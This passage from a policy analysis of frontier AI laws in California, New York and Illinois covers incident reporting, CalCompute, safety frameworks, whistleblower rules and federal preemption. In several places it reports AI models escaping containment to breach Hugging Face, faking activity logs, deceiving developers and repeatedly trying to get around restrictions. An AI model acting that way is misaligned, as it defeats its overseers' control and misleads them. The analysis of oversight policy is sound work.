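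Companies also had less reason to fight over the deadline once New York adopted California's definition, because the deadline then applied to very few events. The original act would have required a report of the stolen weights by Thursday, whether or not anyone was hurt. The amended act has the same deadline but does not apply to the theft until it injures someone. The sponsors kept the deadline, the more visible part of the duty, but gave up the broader definition that would have produced most of the reports.

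### What developers have reported since January 2026

Nobody outside the California government knows how many reports developers have filed under SB 53. The law exempts incident reports from the state's public records act, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to send the legislature its first anonymized summary until January 1, 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying." Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that no known breakout had clearly met the state definition. Reporting duties in New York and Illinois begin in January 2027, and the first public summary in Illinois is not due until 2029.

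Officials have mostly learned of incidents in other ways. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack became public, and sued the company in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable." The public can also report incidents through the Cal OES portal, so a company attacked by a model could file a report itself, but Cal OES only has to review reports from developers.

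In Europe, OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Even there, the company's legal duty to report is uncertain. Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death, serious damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. A developer that has not signed the Code could more easily argue that it did not have to report.

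Federal reporting is also largely voluntary. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The company had itself told the government. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and appointed an official to design a process. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires such reports.

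### Proposals for a wider definition

In August, OpenAI joined those urging California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that include expanding incident reporting. The concession opponents won in September 2025 may therefore not last, though the legislature would have to change the law to undo it.

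In Congress, Lori Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, has proposed revisions that would extend incident reporting to near misses, models that deceive their developers, and incidents a developer should have known about.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as the theft of model weights that no one has yet used. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends covering near misses along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. The aviation industry has long collected near-miss reports because near misses are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. Deciding which near misses to cover is difficult because a large developer's models may try to get around a restriction thousands of times a day, and requiring a report of every attempt would make the important ones hard to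 find.

SB 53 covers deception only when it increases catastrophic risk, and that condition makes the Hugging Face case hard to decide. Without it, developers would still disagree about what counts as deception by a model. Faked activity logs are a fairly clear example, but it is less clear whether taking an unexpected shortcut to finish a task would count.

The "should have known" test would change developers' incentives the most. When the reporting deadline depends on what a company has discovered, a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report. OpenAI's own technical report showed that it had missed several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Under Trahan's test, a regulator could argue that OpenAI should have reported the earlier escapes, weeks before its models reached Hugging Face.

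Like the reasonable care standard, the "should have known" test invites judgment in hindsight, and a company that fears a penalty for missing warning signs may be less willing to admit that they existed. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbors, which would protect developers that report early and candidly. American aviation regulators do something similar for pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. A safe harbor could work alongside the test if it covered companies that reported late but voluntarily and kept the penalties for those that said nothing.

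## CalCompute and public computing for researchers

Under CalCompute, the state of California would plan, and perhaps later build, a public computing cluster for academics, startups and safety researchers. Most other provisions of the frontier bills place requirements on developers instead. The plan appeared in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and later became law in SB 53, but it still has no known funding.

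The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that universities usually study whether new technologies are safe, but lack the computing power to work at the scale of the large AI developers. A university team can send prompts to a closed model over the internet, but to study how a large open-weight model works inside, or how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards, it has to run the model itself on many expensive chips. The team can rent these chips, but mostly from companies with their own stake in AI. A volunteer nonprofit, also called CalCompute, that campaigns for the state to build the cluster says Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two thirds of the world's cloud market.

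The nonprofit compares the plan with a federal pilot, the National AI Research Resource, which has computing power equal to about 5,000 H100 chips. Those chips would take about 19 months to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold for a frontier model. A state cluster of that size could support many safety experiments, but it couldn't compete with the leading developers.

Renting 5,000 chips all year at $2 an hour would cost about $88 million. Buying them at 2024 prices of roughly $30,000 each would cost $150 million, plus electricity, buildings and staff. Owning is cheaper if researchers keep the chips in steady use for several years, but the chips become outdated in that time. SB 53 requires a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform," so the state could not just give researchers vouchers for commercial services.

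### From consultants to a consortium

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have had California's Department of Technology hire consultants to plan the CalCompute cluster. The bill listed research into the safe deployment of large AI models as the cluster's first objective. The consultants would also have had to consider how the state could use its computing resources in a security, health or natural disaster emergency. The Assembly's privacy committee wanted the cluster in the state's university system, and Wiener agreed to keep working on that change.

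Later drafts replaced the consultants with a consortium in the Government Operations Agency, and SB 53 kept this arrangement.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plans the cluster | Consultants to the Department of Technology | Consortium in the Government Operations Agency | Consortium of 14 in the same agency |
| Preferred host | Not settled | University of California | University of California |
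| Plan due | No date in the committee's summary | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Funding | State budget, donations, grants and local funds | Takes effect only if a budget act funds it | Takes effect only if a budget act or other measure funds it |

In SB 53, the California Legislature gave four of the consortium's 14 seats to universities and national laboratories, four to technology experts, three to labor organizations and three to public interest groups such as consumer advocates. Members receive reimbursement for expenses but no pay. In their report, they must estimate the cost of the cluster, suggest funding sources, and propose rules for who may use it. The consortium dissolves once the legislature has the report, and the section does not require the state to build anything afterward.

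The safety purpose also became less prominent. SB 53 calls for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable," but it reserves none of the computing for safety research. A consortium could reasonably recommend giving most of it to medical researchers or startups.

### A deadline without a budget

The section has no legal effect until the legislature appropriates money for its purpose, so until then the agency has no duty to convene the consortium or deliver a report by January 1, 2027. *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the State of California's list of required reports, gives that due date and shows no filing.

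The 2026 budget shows little sign of money for CalCompute. The Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5 on State Administration's *Agenda* (2026) for April 28 includes a request to implement SB 53, but it is for the Department of Technology, which wanted one permanent manager and $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants. The Government Operations Agency's requests that day included $4 million for a program on college teaching but nothing for CalCompute. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026) lists $152 million in one-time spending for the university in the enacted budget, but has no line for CalCompute. Neither document covers the whole state budget. The volunteer group, which has good reason to announce an appropriation, lists none.

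Those volunteers launched a fundraising appeal for $13,700 to write the report themselves, with $3,700 for AI language models and $10,000 to rent computing power. They might persuade legislators to fund the project, but they aren't the consortium that SB 53 describes, and their report could not replace an official one.

Demand for public computing has meanwhile grown. inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that California's community colleges are asking the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network. The University of California is considering something similar but has not formally proposed it. These plans are mainly about alternatives to products such as ChatGPT, so they would not necessarily give safety researchers what CalCompute promised.

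### What CalCompute offered supporters

One theory is that CalCompute helped Wiener build a coalition. A bill about catastrophic risk appeals mostly to people who already worry about it, but a public computing cluster gives other groups a reason to support the bill. Universities could host the cluster, small companies could use it, and critics of concentrated corporate power could see it as a public alternative to the big cloud companies. It also helps a sponsor answer the charge that safety rules only burden innovation.

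*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called CalCompute "an industrial policy for AI." It also said that SB 53 creates a cluster that "provides AI infrastructure for startups and researchers," which was an exaggeration, since the law provides only for a plan. Newsom's signing announcement likewise presented CalCompute as the part of the law that promotes innovation.

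The University of California's behavior fits the theory best. It registered support for SB 53, a bill that otherwise regulates companies, and it stood to gain a computing cluster and permission to accept private donations for it. Unions also stood to gain. The March 2025 version of the bill allowed labor representatives on the consortium but did not guarantee them a set number of seats. The final law gives them three and calls for an assessment of how the cluster can use the existing public workforce. The state labor federation and SEIU California supported the bill, although unions had other reasons to want rules for AI companies.

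Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored both bills, is a harder case. It belongs to a network that campaigns against concentrated economic power, so a public cluster suits its aims better than a rule about biological weapons does. The Economic Security Project, part of the same network, and Encode, another of the bills' sponsors, have since partnered with the volunteer group. This is good evidence that both wanted CalCompute, but it doesn't show that either would have refused to sponsor a bill without it.

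Supporters' public statements are weaker evidence for the theory than one might expect. Wiener's press release quotes eight people, including startup executives and university researchers who might have used the cluster, but none of them names CalCompute. Most talk about risk and transparency, though the head of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, said the bill "democratizes AI." Anthropic's letter of support, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed, summarizes the main parts of SB 53 but omits CalCompute.

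### Whether it won over any opponents

Lofgren and Eshoo praised CalCompute in their August 2024 letter but still opposed SB 1047. This suggests that CalCompute did little to soften the opposition, since people who liked it would be the most likely to move toward the bill.

Fei-Fei Li opposed SB 1047 even though she had served on the federal task force that designed the National AI Research Resource and had argued for years that universities needed public computing. Other academics were divided. The volunteer group's history of the bill lists Stuart Russell, Hinton and Bengio among its supporters, and Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun among its opponents. Researchers on both sides could have used a public cluster, so the offer of CalCompute doesn't explain why they disagreed.

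CalCompute also failed to win over many startups, which signed Y Combinator's letter against SB 1047 even though the bill promised small companies access to computing they could not otherwise afford. Their reaction made sense because the cluster was years away and had no budget, while the founders feared, often wrongly, that the bill's penalties would soon apply to them.

Trade associations did not respond to CalCompute either. In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies thanked Wiener for recent changes to SB 53 and asked for more, including on trade secrets and fines. The part of their letter that the committee printed does not mention CalCompute. There is no good evidence that it changed any opponent's position, although it may have kept a few organizations from becoming opponents, which the letters would not show.

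### Could it have passed alone?

SB 53 came close to testing whether CalCompute would draw opposition on its own. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), a copy of the early bill in a database of AI legislation, contains only the two provisions in its title. The Senate first voted on May 28 and approved this shorter bill 37–0, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after Newsom's experts had published their report. The Senate approved the final version 29–8 in September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

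A plan for public computing could therefore probably have passed without safety rules attached. But early votes in the California Senate are weak evidence, because companies often organize later. SB 1047 passed its first Senate vote 32–1 with its liability rules and release ban in place, and its last 30–9. CalCompute was in both bills from the first vote to the last, but Wiener still lost votes on each.

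Legislators can also pass a plan much more easily than they can fund it, because the funding has to compete with schools, health care and everything else in the budget.

### An easy provision to leave alone

The rival explanation for CalCompute's survival is that opponents had no reason to attack it. It imposes no duty on any company. The California Legislature marked SB 53 as containing no appropriation, so critics of public spending had little to object to. Cloud companies might dislike a large public competitor, but a report by unpaid volunteers doesn't threaten them. They or their suppliers might also sell equipment to the state if it ever built the cluster.

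This explains the opponents' silence well. None of Anthropic's fifteen requests in 2024 concerned CalCompute, and Newsom did not mention it when he vetoed SB 1047. But it doesn't explain why Wiener made CalCompute one of only two provisions in the first version of SB 53, which the coalition theory explains better.

The two explanations are compatible. CalCompute gave some supporters a reason to join, and it created almost no political difficulty because the legislature had put off deciding how to fund it. Its survival is poor evidence that Wiener could resist industry pressure, because nobody had seriously tried to remove it.

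### Empire AI in New York

New York funded its public computing before it regulated frontier models. Hochul proposed Empire AI, a consortium of the state's public and private universities, in January 2024, and the state budget provided most of the money that spring. The CalCompute volunteers put its size at $400 million and call it the closest American equivalent to their project. The first machines, at the University at Buffalo, were running by the end of 2024, several months before Bores introduced the RAISE Act.

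Universities already had Empire AI, so it could not have been an incentive for them to support the RAISE Act. The act mentions the consortium only to exempt it. The exemption probably has little practical effect, since the consortium's income is far below the $500 million in revenue that triggers the full duties. But several members, including Columbia and Cornell, exceed that figure on their own, and the exemption avoids any argument over whether their revenue should count. It also removes one reason for universities to oppose the act.

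The legislature passed the RAISE Act without offering new computing resources, so a frontier bill can evidently win a majority without a provision like CalCompute. Empire AI, the computing cluster for which Hochul had secured the money, did not make her more willing to accept strict rules either. She still insisted on removing the release ban and most of the act's other stronger provisions.

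## Published safety frameworks and whistleblower protection

Like CalCompute, the disclosure duties at the center of SB 53 survived, although they place requirements on developers and CalCompute does not. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, and not mislead the public about either. SB 53 also protects some employees who report danger. New York and Illinois adopted the same disclosure duties, but New York left out the employee protection, which few opponents had rejected in principle.

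### What a framework must cover

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, shows that a large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- reducing the risks that its assessments find
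- reviewing those assessments and precautions before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to safety incidents
- making sure that its own staff carry all this out
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that evades oversight

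The developer decides what its safety framework says about each topic. California State Assembly staff noted that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company that never uses outside assessors could therefore comply by saying so.

New York's amended RAISE Act lists the same subjects as California's law but requires a description "in detail." That wording gives the attorney general a basis to argue that a vague framework falls short, though nobody can test that argument until the act takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly kept California's wording.

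The EU Code of Practice requires less public disclosure but more substantive safety measures. A developer that signs it must define measurable levels of risk, decide which levels it would accept, and hold back a model that exceeds them.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, for companies that sign |
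| Must a developer hold back a model that is too risky? | Only if it has promised to | Only if it has promised to | Only if it has promised to | Yes, by its own criteria |
| Who automatically sees the full framework? | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | The auditor | The AI Office |
| What does the public see? | Framework with redactions | Framework with redactions | Framework with redactions | A summary, where publishing one helps to assess or reduce risk |

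Under the state laws, every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. Much of the required content is trivial, such as the company's website, the release date and the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies can meet the reporting requirement with the system cards they already publish, which describe new models' abilities and test results.

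Developers do not have to publish a report on a model they use only internally. Large developers instead send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses that other schedule, while in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to it.

### What a company may redact

In all three states, a developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

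Some redactions are sensible. Publishing the exact questions a developer uses to test whether a model can help someone make a virus would give away dangerous hints and spoil the test. There seems to be much less reason to hide the level of risk at which a company would delay a release, but a company could try to call that a trade secret too, and SB 53 assigns no official to review redactions.

SB 1047 and SB 53 both allowed trade-secret redactions, though the San Francisco Public Press counts them among the ways lawmakers weakened SB 53. The bigger loss was the attorney general's power under SB 1047 to see the full framework on request. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to use general investigative powers, such as a subpoena, and would first need some reason for suspicion.

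### Company practice before the laws

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks by February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By early 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

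In one respect, the state laws require less than companies had already promised. A framework must describe the developer's thresholds, but the developer need not commit to stopping when a model crosses one. The laws do add enforcement, and they cover companies that had not kept up with those promises. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish a system card until August. Grok 4 is one of the few models that Epoch puts above 10^26 FLOP, so the same delay would violate SB 53 today.

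Newsom's expert group used this practice to make a case for legislation, though its June 2025 report took no position on any particular bill. The group cited industries such as tobacco, where companies had known about dangers from their own research long before the public did, and argued for a "trust but verify" policy under which companies would disclose their practices and outsiders could check them. It also recommended whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

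Until then, SB 53 had contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protection. On July 9, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the disclosure duties and credited the group's recommendations. That made the bill difficult for Newsom to veto, because he had chosen the group's experts himself.

### The remaining opposition to SB 53

In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to accept the EU Code or a federal agreement as compliance. It did not oppose disclosure itself, but argued that California should avoid duplicating or contradicting other rules.

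Duplication is a reasonable complaint when two governments want the same document in different formats. But under the EU Code, officials get the full framework and the public often gets only a summary. If California had accepted a signature on the Code as compliance, OpenAI might not have had to publish the documents that were the main purpose of the bill. Wiener gave the company a small part of what it wanted by allowing the state to let developers follow an equivalent federal standard, but only for incident reports.

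The trade associations' complaint about trade secrets was stronger for the incident reports and internal risk summaries that developers send to the state, since a leak could help a competitor or a thief. SB 53 exempts both from public records requests. For published documents, the rule letting developers redact trade secrets already addressed most of the complaint.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It preferred a federal law but did not think one would come soon enough to keep pace with AI development, and it said the bill would formalize what it and other leading developers already did. It also warned that, without a legal duty, companies would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A company that publishes an alarming test result may lose customers to a rival that publishes nothing, and a common duty removes that advantage. This argument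 is sound, although Anthropic had a commercial interest in making it, because it had already paid for most of the work and some of its rivals had not.

### Europe's dispute over self-regulation

European governments had fought over the same question two years earlier, during the negotiations on the AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would publish model cards, which describe a model's capabilities and limits. There would be no sanctions at first, but governments could add them if developers repeatedly broke the codes.

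The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the technology itself. The California Chamber of Commerce and Newsom later made the same argument against SB 1047. The governments also wanted to protect European developers, including Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which had both lobbied against strict rules for foundation models.

Parliament refused to give up binding duties, and the December 8 deal kept them for all general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful models and fines for violations. The codes kept a smaller role as a way for companies to show that they comply with the law. The three governments therefore lost on their main point. They had also asked for no sanctions at first, and the Commission did have to wait a year before it could fine these developers, but the delay is weak evidence of the governments' influence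 because the Act phased in many of its rules.

SB 53 is in some ways closer to the three governments' proposal than the AI Act is, because developers write their own rules and publish documents about their models. The main difference is that California can penalize a large developer the first time it breaks a promise.

### Why disclosure survived

Supporters of SB 53 say that disclosure is sound policy when nobody knows which safety practices work best. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench bad rules, while one that waits may leave people unprotected. Disclosure gives governments better evidence for the next law. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) likewise called SB 53 a blueprint for measures that generate evidence.

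The disclosure requirements may have passed simply because leading companies already published safety frameworks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the state can enforce. In the bill's findings, the legislature also calls published frameworks an existing industry best practice, though it adds that not all developers report consistently.

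If policy quality decided the outcome, the experts' other recommendations should have done about as well as disclosure, whereas if existing practice decided it, the recommendations that called for new practices should have done worse.

| Experts' recommendation | Did leading developers already do it in 2025? | Result in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety and security practices | Yes | Kept |
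| Disclose tests done before release | Usually | Kept, as summaries |
| Protect whistleblowers | Partly | Kept, for fewer workers |
| Report incidents to the government | Rarely | Kept, but narrowed |
| Have outsiders assess risks | Partly, by choice | Reduced to disclosure |
| Disclose the effects of models after release | Rarely | Left out |

The second explanation fits the pattern better. The experts supported everything in the table, so their support can't explain why only some items survived intact. The case for better evidence applies at least as well to outside assessment and incident reports as to frameworks, yet those are the parts opponents cut.

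But existing practice is also only a partial explanation. It doesn't explain why OpenAI and the trade associations resisted a law that required so little, unless a promise the state can enforce is worth much more than a voluntary one. It also doesn't explain why the disclosure duties entered the bill only in July 2025, since most of the frameworks existed before then. The duties were probably added because of the experts' report, and the companies' existing practice then made it hard for them to argue that disclosure was unworkable. KQED quotes Wiener as saying that he had worked to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom "would sign."

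### Compliance since January 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. This coding model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that the framework required a model with that rating to have safeguards against deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

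OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes for one. Calvin, by then general counsel at Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

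OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant. But a company is in a weak position if it explains its promise only when it releases the model or is accused of breaking the promise, because it could easily have changed its framework instead. SB 53 lets a developer do so at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would not settle the matter, because it covers misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

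State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report July's Hugging Face attack, but the company still had to follow its framework, which must cover the internal use of models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it did. Mission Local reports that the METR and Redwood Research investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. A lawsuit over the attack, which Huo reports California's attorney general filed in November, may bring out more.

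Companies' freedom to change their frameworks also limits the force of Anthropic's argument about competition. KQED cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. Some of these changes may predate SB 53, but the law would not have prevented them, because it requires companies to be honest about their promises but not to keep ambitious ones.

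Two proposals would go beyond disclosure. In May 2026 Senator Gounardes introduced a bill to set minimum standards for large developers' frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026). Constantin reported that OpenAI asked California in August to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. SB 53 had avoided this kind of rule, which would tell companies what to do and not just what to publish.

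### Whistleblower protection in California

Public support for protecting AI whistleblowers grew in May 2024, when reporters revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticize the company and possibly losing their shares. OpenAI apologized and dropped the practice. Even Lofgren and Eshoo, who opposed SB 1047, supported its whistleblower rules. The dispute was over whom the rules should protect and what those people could report.

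SB 53 protects a "covered employee," meaning one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law's disclosure rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The section does not protect disclosures to the press.

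Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a report probably contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Illinois copied nearly all of these provisions.

According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts of SB 53 protected a much wider group, including contractors. Wiener later said he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes. In 2024, Anthropic had asked him to drop duties covering contractors, so the change matches an opponent's request, but nobody has shown who asked for it in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticizes the lack of compensatory and punitive damages,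 which gives lawyers less reason to take a case.

### Why New York left it out

MultiState notes that earlier drafts of the RAISE Act protected whistleblowers and the final act does not. The protection was apparently already gone when the legislature first passed the bill in June 2025, so Hochul's negotiations with the sponsors probably don't explain its absence.

The most likely reason is that New York already had a broad whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower statute protects employees in every industry who report violations of the law, but is narrower than New York's. Since 2022, New York's statute has also protected former employees and individual contractors, and it covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even if the employer has broken no law.

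Suppose three people working for a developer learn that its new model can help make a biological weapon, and they report this to the attorney general. The developer has broken a rule if it skipped a test that its framework promised, but not if the framework never promised the test.

| Who reports | California, promised test skipped | California, no rule broken | New York, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
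| Safety tester on staff | Protected | Protected by SB 53 | Protected |
| Sales engineer on staff | Protected by the general law | Probably not protected | Protected |
| Self-employed contractor | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Protected |

The sales engineer's position in California shows why a special whistleblower rule matters more there. When developers choose their own precautions, a dangerous decision may not violate any rule, and a statute that covers only reports of violations doesn't protect an employee who reports that decision.

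New York workers still lack some of the protections in SB 53. The RAISE Act doesn't require an anonymous internal channel, and under the state's general law, employees are usually expected to try to alert their employer before going to the authorities, except in cases such as imminent danger. Employees who fear retaliation may find it harder to tell their employer than to tell the authorities.

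## Federal override of state laws

California, New York and Illinois can enforce their frontier AI laws only as long as Congress lets them. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. This is called preemption. Most of the opposition to other provisions of frontier bills came from companies and trade associations, but many of them wanted preemption. States, unions, child-safety groups and AI safety advocates opposed it.

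Congress can override state laws in three ways:

- **Freeze.** Congress stops states from regulating a subject but writes no rule of its own. It did this in 1998 with taxes on internet access, at first for three years. It kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.
- **Replacement.** Congress writes a federal rule and makes it the only one. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 replaced a stricter California law on junk email before that law could take effect.
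- **Federal minimum.** Congress writes a rule for the whole country and lets states go further, as it does with the minimum wage.

Under a freeze, Illinois could not enforce its yearly audit, and nothing would take its place. Under a replacement, developers would follow only the audit rule Congress wrote, even if it was weaker. Under a federal minimum, Illinois could keep its own audit if it was stricter.

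| Date | Proposal | Type of override | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Freeze for ten years | Senate removed it |
| December 2025 | Provision for the annual defense bill | Freeze | Left out of the bill |
| December 2025 | Executive order | None by itself; lawsuits and pressure on states | Signed December 11 |
| March 2026 | White House recommendations | Replacement by a light national standard | Not enacted |
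| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Replacement for three years | Rewritten |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Permanent replacement on three subjects | In committee |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Replacement on certain risks | Talks stalled |
| November 2026 | SAFE AI Act outline | Federal minimum | No bill text yet |

### The vote of July 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz wrote the Senate version, which put broadband grants at risk for states that kept regulating AI. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans objected to threatening the grants and thought their own states had valuable AI laws.

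Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a milder, five-year version with Cruz. The AFL-CIO (2025), the largest American union federation, told senators that this compromise was "dangerously worse" than the original. Most Republican governors also opposed the moratorium, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, as did parents whose children had died after being harmed online. Blackburn abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on July 1 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025).

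The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own provision because, without Blackburn's support, he had already lost. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the Senate then passed the budget bill only 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Republican leaders could not have passed the bill if they had lost one more vote, so a few senators who disliked the moratorium had great leverage.

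The moratorium's defeat is still one of the opposition's clearest successes on any provision. Cruz wanted to keep the moratorium but lost it when a senator whose support he needed changed sides.

Opponents of the AI moratorium were hardly thinking about frontier models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. No state had yet enacted a frontier law. Wiener announced the disclosure duties in SB 53 eight days after the vote, so he benefited from the moratorium's defeat, which other people had secured for other reasons.

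### Lawsuits instead of a statute

Republican leaders tried again that fall to pass an override, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to House members on November 20 that an override would strip communities of the ability to protect workers and the public. State legislators and attorneys general also objected, and the bill text released on December 7 did not include the override.

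Four days later President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with listed laws could lose some broadband money. California was the most exposed, because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

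An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The group is right about presidents, but agencies can sometimes override state law, though only with power that Congress has given them. Congress has given no agency general authority over AI developers.

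The task force therefore has to persuade judges, and one of its main arguments is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. Andreessen Horowitz made the same argument against SB 1047 in 2024. The Supreme Court had already weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A law that makes companies publish documents about models they sell in California would probably be easier to defend than the pork ban.

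In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a law that would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a minimally burdensome national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under this proposal, states could still enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and decide how their own agencies use AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon."

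### From the June draft to the July bill

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered states more in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would override laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model but leave alone laws on how people use one. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Similar federal duties, which state attorneys general could help enforce, would replace these state laws. Other laws would have no real substitute. For example, voluntary standards would partly replace California's requirement to label AI-generated images.

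The override would end after three years. If Congress kept the federal duties but let the override lapse, states could add to those duties again, and the federal duties would become a minimum. The history of the internet tax ban suggests that Congress might have extended the override instead.

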